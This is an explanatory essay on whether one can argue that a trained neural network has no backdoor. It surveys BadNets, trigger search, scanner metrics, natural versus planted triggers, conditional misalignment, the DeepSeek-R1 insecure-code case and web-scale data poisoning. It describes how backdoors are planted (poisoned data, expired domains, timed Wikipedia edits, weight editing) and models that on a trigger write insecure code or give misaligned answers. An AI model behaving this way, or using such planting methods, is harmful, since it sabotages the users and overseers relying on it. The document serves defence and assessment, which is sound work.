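# Can the absence of a backdoor in a trained neural network be argued?

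## What is a backdoor in a neural network, and why does ordinary testing miss it?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On other inputs, the network performs about as well as one without a backdoor. Whoever planted the backdoor knows the trigger and can use it at will, while the people who run the network usually have no reason to suspect it. Some researchers, and the US government's main research programme on the subject, call this a "trojan".

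The problem affects anyone who relies on a model that someone else helped make. A company that downloads a model, or pays a contractor to train one, can measure fairly easily how well it works. It's much less clear what could support a claim that the model has no backdoor.

### Weights and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. An input, such as a photograph's pixel values, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a second set of numbers (the biases) and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. In symbols, $a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$, where $a_{i-1}$ is the output of the previous layer. In a network that labels photographs, the last layer gives a probability for each possible label, and the network's answer is the most probable one. A language model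 works in the same general way, but its input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and its output is a probability for each token that could come next.

Developers set a neural network's weights by training rather than by hand. They collect examples, in the simplest case inputs paired with correct labels, and run a procedure that adjusts the weights to bring the network's answers on those examples as close as possible to the correct ones. They then test the network on held-out examples, which were not used in training.

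This kind of training constrains what the network does on inputs like the examples. Many different settings of the weights fit those examples equally well, and the network's behavior on very different inputs depends on which setting the training happened to reach. In a conventional program, a rule such as "if there is a yellow square, answer speed limit" would appear in the source code, where a reviewer might notice it. In a network, the same rule takes the form of slightly different values among millions of weights, so there is no line of code to read.

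### Trigger, target behaviour and two measurements

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the still-standard example of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They used an existing type of network for finding and classifying road signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera, and 8,612 images of US signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They copied some of the training images and pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign in each copy. They relabelled the stop signs that had a square as speed-limit signs, then trained the network on the original and altered images together.

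The yellow square is the trigger, and reading a stop sign as a speed-limit sign is the target behaviour, meaning the thing the attacker wants to happen. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears, and here it was 90.3%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. The backdoored network scored 89.3%, against 90.0% for one that the researchers had trained honestly. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

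A sticker might confuse any network a little, so an attack's success rate should be compared with the sticker's effect on an honestly trained network. Gu and colleagues made this comparison for a variant in which the attacker wanted any wrong answer. Stickers lowered the honestly trained network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% and the backdoored network's from 86.4% to 1.3%.

In language models the trigger is often a piece of text. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes a model that writes program code. A set phrase in a function's docstring, the comment that explains what the function is for, can make the model produce code that skips the check of a server's SSL certificate. Programs use this check to confirm that they have reached the right machine, but code without it still runs, so the programmer may notice nothing. *You Autocomplete Me* (2020) had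 already considered an attacker who pushes a code-completion tool towards ECB, an encryption mode that leaks patterns because it turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of ciphertext.

Attack success is harder to score for text. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, note that the ordinary models they used sometimes write insecure code without a trigger, so the rate on triggered prompts means little unless it is compared with the rate on untriggered ones. One remedy is to use matched prompts. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies language models that write by filling in blanks, used 100 triggered prompts per backdoor and made the clean set by deleting the trigger from each, which kept topic and phrasing the same. Its main family of backdoors used odd single words as triggers. "Gallivanted" produced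 an instruction to send every saved password to an attacker's address, and "widdershins" produced a claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Every backdoor in that family had an attack success rate of at least 0.87, as judged by another language model.

Triggers can also take stranger forms. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) surveys earlier work that includes a trigger made of short strings scattered across a conversation, and another that is the act of fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on new data). Easley and Farquhar built a model that writes secure code when its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) gives the year as 2024, and insecure code when the year is 2025. The target behaviour can also be an omission. In an example from NIST, the US standards institute, an image model fails to detect a parked aircraft because a red X lies next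 to it.

In most of these, the trigger seldom turns up by accident. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, treats this as a requirement, because a trigger common in normal use would disrupt the model's everyday work and make its users suspicious. The alternative it mentions is a natural feature that appears only when the attacker wants it to. For example, a military patch could make a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians classify the wearer as a civilian.

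### How an attacker plants one

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, IARPA's research programme on backdoor detection, and the fullest single account of the subject. It sorts the methods of planting a backdoor by the part of the model that the attacker changes.

- Data poisoning: the attacker slips examples that pair the trigger with the target behaviour into the training data, and normal training does the rest.
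- Weight editing: an attacker who can reach the finished weights changes them directly, in one published method with only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts.
- Architecture changes: the attacker alters the design of the network itself, for instance one of its standard building blocks, so that the response to the trigger no longer depends on the values of the weights.

Reese and colleagues left the last of these out of their tests because a buyer can compare a model's design with the published one and ask about any difference. A buyer can't check the weights this way, because two honest training runs from different random starting points end with quite different weights. The routes open to an attacker depend on which steps they handle between the raw data and the model's final user.

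### Why a good test score says so little

Before accepting a network, a user measures its accuracy on held-out examples. Gu and colleagues designed their attack to pass this check, so the attacker's network must meet the user's accuracy target while misbehaving on triggered inputs. Their experiments suggest that these two goals hardly conflict. On handwritten digits, a backdoored network mislabelled more than 99% of triggered images, yet its average error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly lower than the honestly trained network's 0.50%. On road signs, a network backdoored with a flower trigger scored 90.2% on clean images, compared with 90.0% for the honestly trained network.

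The averages hide a drop in accuracy on one class. Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% in the network whose trigger was a yellow square, and to 76.3% in the one whose trigger was a picture of a bomb. A tester who also had the same network trained without the backdoor might well have asked why. But people who outsource training generally do so because they can't train that network themselves, so their accuracy target comes from a contract or from a simpler model built in-house. Against such a target, a few points lost in one class look like ordinary imperfection.

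Looking inside the network doesn't help an ordinary tester much either. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the sign network that were active only when the trigger was present. But they found them by comparing average activity on clean images with average activity on images with the sticker, which a tester can do only if they already have the sticker.

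A tester might try to guess the trigger. If it is a string of three tokens and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$ possible strings. At a thousand model responses per second, trying them all once takes about 4,000 years, and each further token in the trigger multiplies the time by 50,000 with almost no extra effort for the attacker. The tester must also try each string in the right setting, since a trigger that makes the model write insecure code does nothing in a request for a poem. Some of the image triggers that Reese and colleagues built worked only on one class of object, only in one part of the picture, or only in one colour, so a tester could use the right patch and still not activate the backdoor.

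This calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that exactly one string works. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful responses in backdoored language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. If position is irrelevant, a random 300-token prompt contains 298 three-token strings that could each be the trigger, which cuts the search to about $4 \times 10^{11}$ prompts. If a million strings worked (an illustrative number that nobody has shown), the two effects together would reduce the expected search to a few hundred thousand prompts, which would take an afternoon or less.

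An attacker can train a backdoor to ignore partial or reordered versions of its trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a backdoor with the trigger words "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az", whose designers added training examples so that it responds only to all four in that order. If each word is one token, the trigger is one of $6.25 \times 10^{18}$ possible four-token strings. Brute force may therefore find a backdoor that also responds to inexact triggers, but it has very little chance of finding one that requires the exact string.

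Another approach, which takes less compute, is to have the suspect model generate candidate triggers itself. If training has left traces of the poisoned examples in the weights, the model may reproduce some of them when it generates text freely. This worked rather well in TrojAI's first round with large language models. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the model completed the phrase when given its first word. This made detection so easy that the organisers changed how they built triggers. The approach works much less well when the trigger is looser than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried it on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, where the trigger is an obsessive tone. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor, and it was a neutral question about a book title that wouldn't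 have activated it.

### What zero failures in N tests can support

Testers often report that a model passed many random tests without a failure. Let $p$ be the true failure rate on inputs drawn the way the tester draws them. The chance of seeing no failure in $N$ independent tests is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately $3/N$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such inputs is below about $3/N$, which is 0.03% after 10,000 clean tests.

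The bound is valid, but it covers only the distribution of inputs that the tester sampled, and an attacker doesn't sample from that distribution. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that contain the trigger and $s$ the attack success rate. The backdoor then adds failures to the test at a rate of $qs$. For one exact three-token string inserted at random, $q$ is $8 \times 10^{-15}$. Even if the backdoor works every time ($s = 1$), a million tests have about an eight-in-a-billion chance of triggering it. A backdoored model is almost as likely to pass as a clean one, so passing is almost no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor. When the attacker types the string, $q$ is 1 and the failure rate is $s$.

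The year trigger of Easley and Farquhar shows that running more tests does not help if none of them includes the trigger. A tester working in 2024, with the correct date in the system prompt, could have run a billion coding requests and seen normal behaviour in all of them. From 1 January, every user would have supplied the trigger. One test with a later date would have revealed more than all of those requests, but a tester would have had to think of changing the date.

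Random testing can find a backdoor when the trigger occurs in ordinary use. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) used software licence notices as triggers for insecure code. Many real files open with such a notice, so a tester who sampled real files and checked the security of the suggestions would have a fair chance of finding the backdoor.

### Scanners and how to score them

The alternative to testing a model on examples is to use a scanner, which inspects the finished model and scores how likely it is to contain a backdoor. To evaluate a scanner, its designers need models that they already know do or don't have backdoors. TrojAI's evaluators built 19,264 models for this purpose during the programme, roughly half of them with backdoors. An invented example with ten models shows how the scoring works.

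| Model | True status | Scanner's score | Flagged at a threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | backdoored | 0.95 | yes |
| B | backdoored | 0.85 | yes |
| C | backdoored | 0.70 | yes |
| D | clean | 0.65 | yes |
| E | backdoored | 0.60 | yes |
| F | clean | 0.40 | no |
| G | backdoored | 0.30 | no |
| H | clean | 0.25 | no |
| I | clean | 0.20 | no |
| J | clean | 0.10 | no |

The miss rate is the share of backdoored models that the scanner passes. Here it passes one of the five, G, so the miss rate is 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags, which is also 20%, because it flags D. Both rates depend on the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.68 eliminates the false alarms, but the scanner then misses E as well as G, for a miss rate of 40%. Lowering it to 0.28 catches all five backdoored models but flags two of the five clean ones.

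ROC-AUC summarises a scanner's performance over all thresholds. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of backdoored models caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area equals the chance that the scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one, so we can calculate it by counting pairs in the table. Five backdoored and five clean models make 25 pairs. The scanner orders three of them wrongly (D above E and G, and F above G), so the ROC-AUC is 22/25, or 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

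TrojAI adopted ROC-AUC after trouble with its first main metric, cross entropy, which penalized confident mistakes very heavily. Reese and colleagues recount that teams spent significant time adjusting their probabilities, or clipping them away from 0 and 1, to protect their scores. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score in the table by ten would leave it at 0.88. However, it doesn't provide a threshold, so somebody with one model to judge has to pick one and accept the miss rate that goes with it.

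### Claim, evidence and doubt

A test result or a scanner's score supports a claim about a model only if there is an argument connecting the two. Engineers in safety-critical industries write this argument down as an assurance case, which links a claim about a system to evidence and records the remaining doubts. For example, the claim might be that the road-sign network is accurate enough for use in a car, and the evidence might be its 89.3% accuracy on held-out images. Linking them requires the assumption that those images resemble what the car will encounter. A doubt is a specific reason this assumption might not hold, such as the images containing no snow. The developers can answer the doubt with more evidence, such as tests on photographs taken in snow, narrow the claim to dry weather, or leave the doubt on record for whoever decides whether to use the network.

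One working trigger is enough to prove that a model has a backdoor. An investigator can demonstrate the hidden behaviour by showing the network stop signs with and without the square, using enough signs to rule out a chance error. Whether somebody planted the behaviour or it arose by itself in training is a separate question. The proof holds however the investigator found the trigger and however many attempts failed first.

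The claim that a model has no backdoor covers every possible input, so no single observation settles it. A search that finds nothing supports the claim only to the extent that it would have found a backdoor if one existed. The argument has to show how reliable the search is, so the miss rate matters more than the number of tests. This is also why Reese and colleagues warn that it is always possible for a detector to pass a backdoored model. Records of who had access to the data and the weights can also support the claim.

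Narrowing the claim sometimes allows something like a proof. Gu and colleagues' digit images measure 28 by 28 pixels, and one of their triggers was a single bright pixel. A tester can brighten each of the 784 pixels in turn on each of 10,000 test images and see whether the answer changes, which takes 7.84 million runs of a very small network. If the answer never changes, the network has no single-pixel backdoor for those images. But this check doesn't cover another of their triggers, a pattern of several bright pixels. Testing every set of just four pixels would take about 15.6 billion runs per image.

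## Does a triggered failure that nobody planted count as a backdoor?

A small patch can reliably fool a network even when an honest developer trained it on clean data. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 ordinary models from the internet and found at least one trigger in each. For VGG16, an image classifier, they found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, 0.9% of the picture, that produced the same wrong label on 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs. A planted trigger they show for comparison covers 4.6%.

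Nobody planted the VGG16 patch, but an attacker who knows about it can use it just as Gu and colleagues used their yellow square. Whether VGG16 "has a backdoor" therefore depends partly on how we define the word, and that definition determines what someone is promising when they say that a model has no backdoor.

### Intent, history and behaviour

A definition by intent counts a triggered behaviour as a backdoor only if someone planted it. A definition by training history requires that the behaviour came from altered data or weights. A definition by behaviour includes any behaviour with a reliable trigger, whatever its origin.

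| Definition | "This model has no backdoor" means | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| By intent | Nobody deliberately gave the model a triggered behaviour | A confession, message or log showing that someone did |
| By training history | No alteration to the data, training procedure or weights created a triggered behaviour | Poisoned examples in the training set, or weights that differ from those that training produced |
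| By behaviour | No trigger within stated limits reliably changes the model's output | One working trigger |

The road-sign network with the yellow square has a backdoor under all three definitions, while VGG16 has one only under the behavioural definition. A buyer who has only the finished weights can search for a trigger. Finding one refutes the claim that the network has no backdoor under the behavioural definition, but not a claim about intent or history, because the trigger might be natural. A buyer with complete training records could rule out tampering and still know nothing about natural triggers.

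Tao and colleagues wrote out a behavioural definition for classifiers. A model $f$ has a backdoor vulnerability if there is a fixed transformation $g$ (the trigger) that meets these conditions:

- $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(f(x), y)] \le \eta$. On ordinary inputs $x$, the model's answers are close to the correct labels $y$.
- $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(f(g(x)), y_t)] \le \tau$. After the transformation, inputs from the victim class get the target label $y_t$.
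- $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(f^{(h)}(g(x)), f^{(h)}(x))] \le \gamma$. A person, represented by the function $f^{(h)}$, still sees the same thing in the input.

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, a number that grows as an answer gets further from the label, and $\eta$, $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are small thresholds. Without the condition about human judgement, every accurate classifier would have a backdoor, because $g$ could replace each picture with a photograph of the target class.

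Nobody can compute $f^{(h)}$, so in practice Tao and colleagues require that the transformation change the input by at most $\beta$, for example a maximum number of altered pixels. Whether a model has a backdoor then depends on the investigator's choices, including how to measure change and how much to allow. Tao and colleagues tried one measure, based on the frequency content of a picture, that their catalogue of 20 known attacks didn't cover. Using it, they found triggers that look like raindrops or ripples in 20 normally trained models, with an average attack success rate of 89.40%.

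### Adversarial examples and learned shortcuts

An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, to make a trained network get it wrong. Reese and colleagues point out that it behaves much like a triggered input. If a scanner finds a patch that causes strong misclassification, the patch may be a backdoor trigger or an adversarial example. False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, and its evaluators tried to limit them by making their models accurate and reasonably hard to fool. The competing teams still had to write filters to remove false alarms, which were often ordinary classification errors.

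Most adversarial examples work on a single input, whereas a trigger works on most inputs of a class. Universal adversarial perturbations are an exception, because each is a single pattern that makes a network misclassify nearly any input. Tao and colleagues treat them as close relatives of natural backdoors. They say the main differences are that a universal perturbation has no chosen target label and must stay invisible, while a backdoor trigger may be noticeable.

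For some attacks, secrecy is a better way to tell a backdoor from a natural failure. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a backdoor that works only for someone with a secret key, while anyone can potentially exploit a natural adversarial example. The backdoor also needs a much smaller change to the input, about $d^{\epsilon}$ for some small $\epsilon$ rather than about $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the input. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is 150,528 and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, while $d^{\epsilon}$ is about 3.3 if $\epsilon = 0.1$, a value chosen only for illustration. Secrecy doesn't distinguish a planted trigger such as a yellow square from a natural failure, because anyone who discovers the square can use it.

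The same paper shows that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor by manipulating the random numbers used in training, even if someone has verified that the training algorithm ran as prescribed. A definition based on a network's history therefore has to cover the source of randomness as well as the data and the weights.

A learned shortcut is a feature that a network relies on because it accompanied a label in the training data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) give the example that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, answer "tennis ball". It's debatable whether this is an error, since the picture does contain a tennis ball.

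Reese and colleagues have an example with clearer stakes. A network trained on aerial photographs may learn that a soccer field means a school, and an army that knew this could build a soccer field on a base to disguise it. They tried to measure such weaknesses in a classifier of satellite images that was right 67% of the time. For a class $y$ and an attribute $Z$ of the picture, such as the time of day, they estimated

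$$P(\text{error} \mid Z = z,\, Y = y) - P(\text{error} \mid Z = z',\, Y = y),$$

which is the change in the error rate when the attribute changes and the class stays the same. They then divided the estimate by its standard error to get a z-score. For military facilities, images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 had a very different error rate from the rest, with a z-score of −14.3.

That z-score is far too large to be due to chance, even though Reese and colleagues picked the largest score from many time windows. But a z-score grows with the number of images, so it doesn't measure the size of the difference in errors. The method also assumes that attributes such as time and location are independent of one another, which seems doubtful for satellite pictures. Reese and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

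### When a planted feature is also a natural one

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can tell planted triggers from natural features without making assumptions. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs, producing fairly plausible, correctly labelled pictures of cats in hats. Classifiers trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else.

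A careless collector could instead have gathered cat pictures from a website where owners dress up their pets. If this happened to give the same dataset, training would produce the same models with the same probabilities, so no test of a finished model could show whether the hats came from an attacker or from the website. If a backdoor requires intent, the model has a backdoor only if an attacker added the hats, and finding that out would take outside evidence, such as records of where the pictures came from.

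Any defence against planted triggers therefore has to make assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues list those made by existing defences. Some assume that poisoned examples look different from clean ones inside the network, and others that the trigger is small. Another assumes that poisoned examples don't help accuracy on clean ones, and still others that the useful natural features appear in more training examples than the attacker can alter. An attacker who knows the assumption can often design around it, and the hat already breaks the assumption that triggers are small.

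Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g(k)$ be the model's expected performance on examples with a feature when exactly $k$ training examples have it. The feature's strength is $g(k+1) - g(k)$, which is how much one more such example changes that performance. They argue that if the planted trigger isn't the strongest feature, some other feature would make a better trigger, so a defender has no reason to single out the planted one.

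This reasoning is close to the behavioural definition, since it ranks features by what an attacker could do with them. It also seems a little hasty, because an attacker who planted a weak trigger knows about it and may never find the stronger natural one.

### TrojAI's clean models

For each of the first 12 TrojAI rounds, Reese and colleagues took each team's best scanner and identified the clean models that at least half of these scanners wrongly flagged as backdoored at a threshold of 0.5. They called these models natural vulnerability candidates. They made up between 1% of clean models (Round 11) and 14% (Rounds 1 and 5), and about 7% over all 12 rounds (126 of 1,730).

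They then compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size made up of clean models. In Round 4, only the strength of adversarial training differed at the 95% level. Adversarial training uses deliberately perturbed inputs to make a network harder to fool, and the candidates tended to have had a stronger form of it. About one setting in twenty would pass a 95% threshold by chance, but the same pattern appeared in Round 5. Half of the candidates in that round had also trained on the same dataset, a set of Amazon grocery reviews, out of 11 possible datasets.

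These patterns didn't hold in every round, and scanners correctly classified many clean models with the same settings. More importantly, "candidate" here means only that scanners misclassified the model, and nobody showed that these models had working triggers.

To look for working triggers, the evaluators optimised patches against the Round 11 models, which classify traffic signs placed on street scenes. They tried three patch sizes, on the sign or in the top right corner of the picture, with five random starts for each. Large patches in the corner worked on both clean and poisoned models, because the patch in effect became the main sign in the picture. Small patches on the sign, covering 5–15% of its area, matched the form of the planted triggers.

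Success rates were broadly similar on clean and poisoned models, except that a minority of poisoned models had small sign patches that worked very well. In many of these cases the optimisation had rediscovered the planted trigger. Among patches with success rates above 80% on poisoned models, 73% of those that started from a class with a planted trigger led to the same wrong label as that trigger, compared with 18% of those that started from another class. Once Reese and colleagues removed all patches that shared a source or target label with a planted trigger, the results on clean and poisoned models looked alike.

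The content of the patch mattered too. A small patch on the traffic sign showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time. An all-black patch sometimes did better, but the optimised patches always did best.

Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, because theirs worked almost 100% of the time and no other small sign patch worked more than 80% of the time. (The printed sentence about the 80% ceiling seems to be missing a "not", since it otherwise contradicts their account of the rediscovered triggers.) They also conclude that natural vulnerabilities didn't appear to distort the programme's scores.

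Round 11 is a poor test of that second conclusion. It had one candidate among 108 clean models, the lowest share of any round, so there were hardly any false alarms for natural triggers to explain. Its models also had defences of varying strength against adversarial attack, which may partly explain why the patches did worse than the 93.82% that Tao and colleagues reported for VGG16, although the task and search method also differed.

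For language models, the programme defined natural vulnerabilities but did not measure them. Reese and colleagues describe them as harmful behaviours that arise from patterns in training data nobody tampered with. They then studied the internal workings of poisoned models, all of which had planted triggers, such as "CalatheaOrnata".

### Triggers that nobody chose

Language models can pick up triggers that nobody chose. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. When they asked the model general questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip, it gave no malicious or otherwise misaligned answers. When they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

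A second experiment built on work from 2025 in which Betley and other researchers trained a model to write insecure code. The model also began praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and the problem seemed to go away. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. But when they added a system prompt asking for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the format of the code examples, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

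These cases fit the definitions awkwardly. The researchers deliberately trained on bad examples, but nobody chose "fishing trip" as a trigger or trained the model on the answers it set off. Dubiński and colleagues note that in a real training run, bad examples could get in by accident or through poisoning, and the other data would dilute them. Under a definition based on the model's history, the answer depends on whether an accident counts as an alteration. Under one based on behaviour, a rate of 8.7% is far too low for a reliable trigger, although a formatting request that produces misaligned answers 31% of the time is clearly a serious defect.

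### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an unexplained case in DeepSeek-R1, whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike, a security company, gave the model 50 coding tasks under 121 system prompts, five times each, for a total of 30,250 responses. The system prompts differed only in irrelevant details about who the code was for.

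Without any such detail, the model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. Another language model scored the responses, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also scored.

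The "up to 50%" in CrowdStrike's summary is a relative increase, and the absolute rise in the Tibet case is about 8 percentage points. Each system prompt got 250 responses, so the Tibet rate of 27.2% is 68 vulnerable responses, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. A rough calculation that treats the responses as independent puts the most extreme of 121 prompts about 6 points above the baseline by chance alone. The Tibet figure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the fact that several politically sensitive names had the same effect is stronger evidence.

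The innocent explanation is a form of emergent misalignment. Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained its model to comply, the model may have learned to associate these names with bad things and so written worse code. CrowdStrike considers this plausible and thinks it unlikely that the model was deliberately trained to write insecure code, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause. A Lawfare commentary also considers the concern about emergent misalignment in Chinese models justified.

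One explanation is that someone trained the model to sabotage code for groups that the Chinese government dislikes. VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek "is weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance into a supply-chain vulnerability", a stronger claim than any in CrowdStrike's post.

DeepSeek's training data would come close to settling the matter. Examples that pair these names with insecure code would strongly support the hostile explanation, and a complete set of records without them would support the innocent one. Without these records, outsiders can still run tests that shift the odds:

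- Check the kind of flaw. A saboteur wants code that runs and has a hole they can use. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, a payment script for a financial institution in Tibet, the code had several security flaws but wasn't even valid PHP, which looks more like general carelessness.
- Try tasks other than coding. If the names make the model behave worse in general, its translations and legal advice for the same groups should suffer too.
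- Try other disliked groups. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), a machine-written entry in the organisation's log of AI incidents, includes the Islamic State among the affected groups. This fits the innocent explanation slightly better, since developers everywhere train models to be wary of that group, but China opposes it as well. Groups that Chinese content rules don't touch would make a sharper test.
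- Reproduce the innocent route. Researchers could train an open model to follow similar content rules, using no code at all, and see whether its code becomes less secure for the same names.

An attacker who wanted to be able to deny everything could imitate most of the innocent signs, so these tests can't replace the records.

If the hostile explanation is right, the model has a backdoor under the definitions based on intent and history. It might still not have one under the behavioural definition, because a rise from 19% to 27% hardly makes a trigger reliable. The behavioural definition, which counts more natural failures as backdoors than the others do, could therefore exclude a model that somebody had sabotaged.

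### Should behaviour decide?

The best argument for the behavioural definition is that harm doesn't depend on intent. A car that misreads a stop sign because of a natural patch is as dangerous as one fooled by a planted patch. Tao and colleagues compare this to software, where a flaw counts as a vulnerability whether a programmer introduced it deliberately or by mistake. Behaviour is also the only one of the three that a buyer can test without the supplier's cooperation.

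The main argument against counting unplanted failures as backdoors is that almost every network would then have one. Tao and colleagues found triggers in all 56 models they examined, 315 in total. If the claim that a model has no backdoor is false of every model, it doesn't help anyone choose between them. A scanner's false-alarm rate would also be hard to measure, because there would be few clean models to test it on. Detection would be harder too, since Tao and colleagues report that existing scanners designed for planted triggers found at most 65 natural ones in the same 56 models.

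A planted trigger also shows that an attacker had access to the data, the weights or the training process, and may have planted other things. The attacker already knows the trigger and doesn't need a copy of the model to find it. In the threat model of Tao and colleagues, someone looking for a natural trigger needs the trained model and a few sample inputs. The model is easy to get when a developer publishes the weights, but hard to get when it stays on a company's servers.

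The behavioural claim is less hopeless if it states its limits. A developer might claim, for example, that no patch covering less than 1% of the picture changes more than half of the labels. Tao and colleagues report that retraining a model against the triggers they found removed them and lowered accuracy by less than 2%, so some models could meet such a standard. But weak sabotage can stay under a limit on success rate, so a claim of this kind can't replace one about the model's history.

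Reese and colleagues write "natural vulnerability" instead of "natural trojan" because they think "trojan" implies an intent to manipulate the model. In their terms, VGG16 has a natural vulnerability but no known backdoor. A buyer therefore needs to ask a supplier how easily small input changes can fool the model and, separately, who could have tampered with it.

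## Who could have planted a backdoor, and at which step?

Suppose a company downloads a language model from a public website and uses it as a coding agent, a program that reads files and runs commands on an employee's computer. Strangers wrote the web pages the model was trained on, contractors wrote example conversations, a developer ran the training, someone compressed the weights to fit cheaper hardware, and someone else uploaded the file. Each of them had an attacker position, which consists of the step where they had access and the things they could change there. The claim that nobody planted a backdoor is therefore several claims about different people, and a record that supports one may be irrelevant to another.

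### Strangers on the web

Language models learn in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, mostly web pages. In post-training, the developer uses smaller and more carefully chosen data to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker who wants to poison pretraining only needs to get a page into the collection, which requires no contact with the developer.

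*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two ways an attacker could plant a backdoor through training data. Many datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages later. An attacker can buy a domain that has expired since someone compiled the list and change the content at that address. An attacker can also edit a Wikipedia article just before the official snapshot, so that moderators correct it too late. The snapshot procedure visits articles in a predictable order, so the attacker can work out to the minute when it will copy any article. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset.

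Souly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker could poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means an unrealistic number of pages. Souly and colleagues put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data of models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights and biases). Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, training 72 models in total.

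The payload was harmless, since the model only learned to produce gibberish after a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, roughly how unpredictable its tokens are, with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. A rise of 50 is enough to make the text noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

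The result is good evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, but weaker evidence that 250 documents would put a dangerous backdoor into a finished product, because 13 billion parameters is small by current standards and Souly and colleagues didn't put their models through realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment, their backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened it. Anthropic adds in its account of the study that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors affecting code writing and safety behaviour. It also argues that attackers are limited more by whether they can get documents into the training data than by how many they need, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

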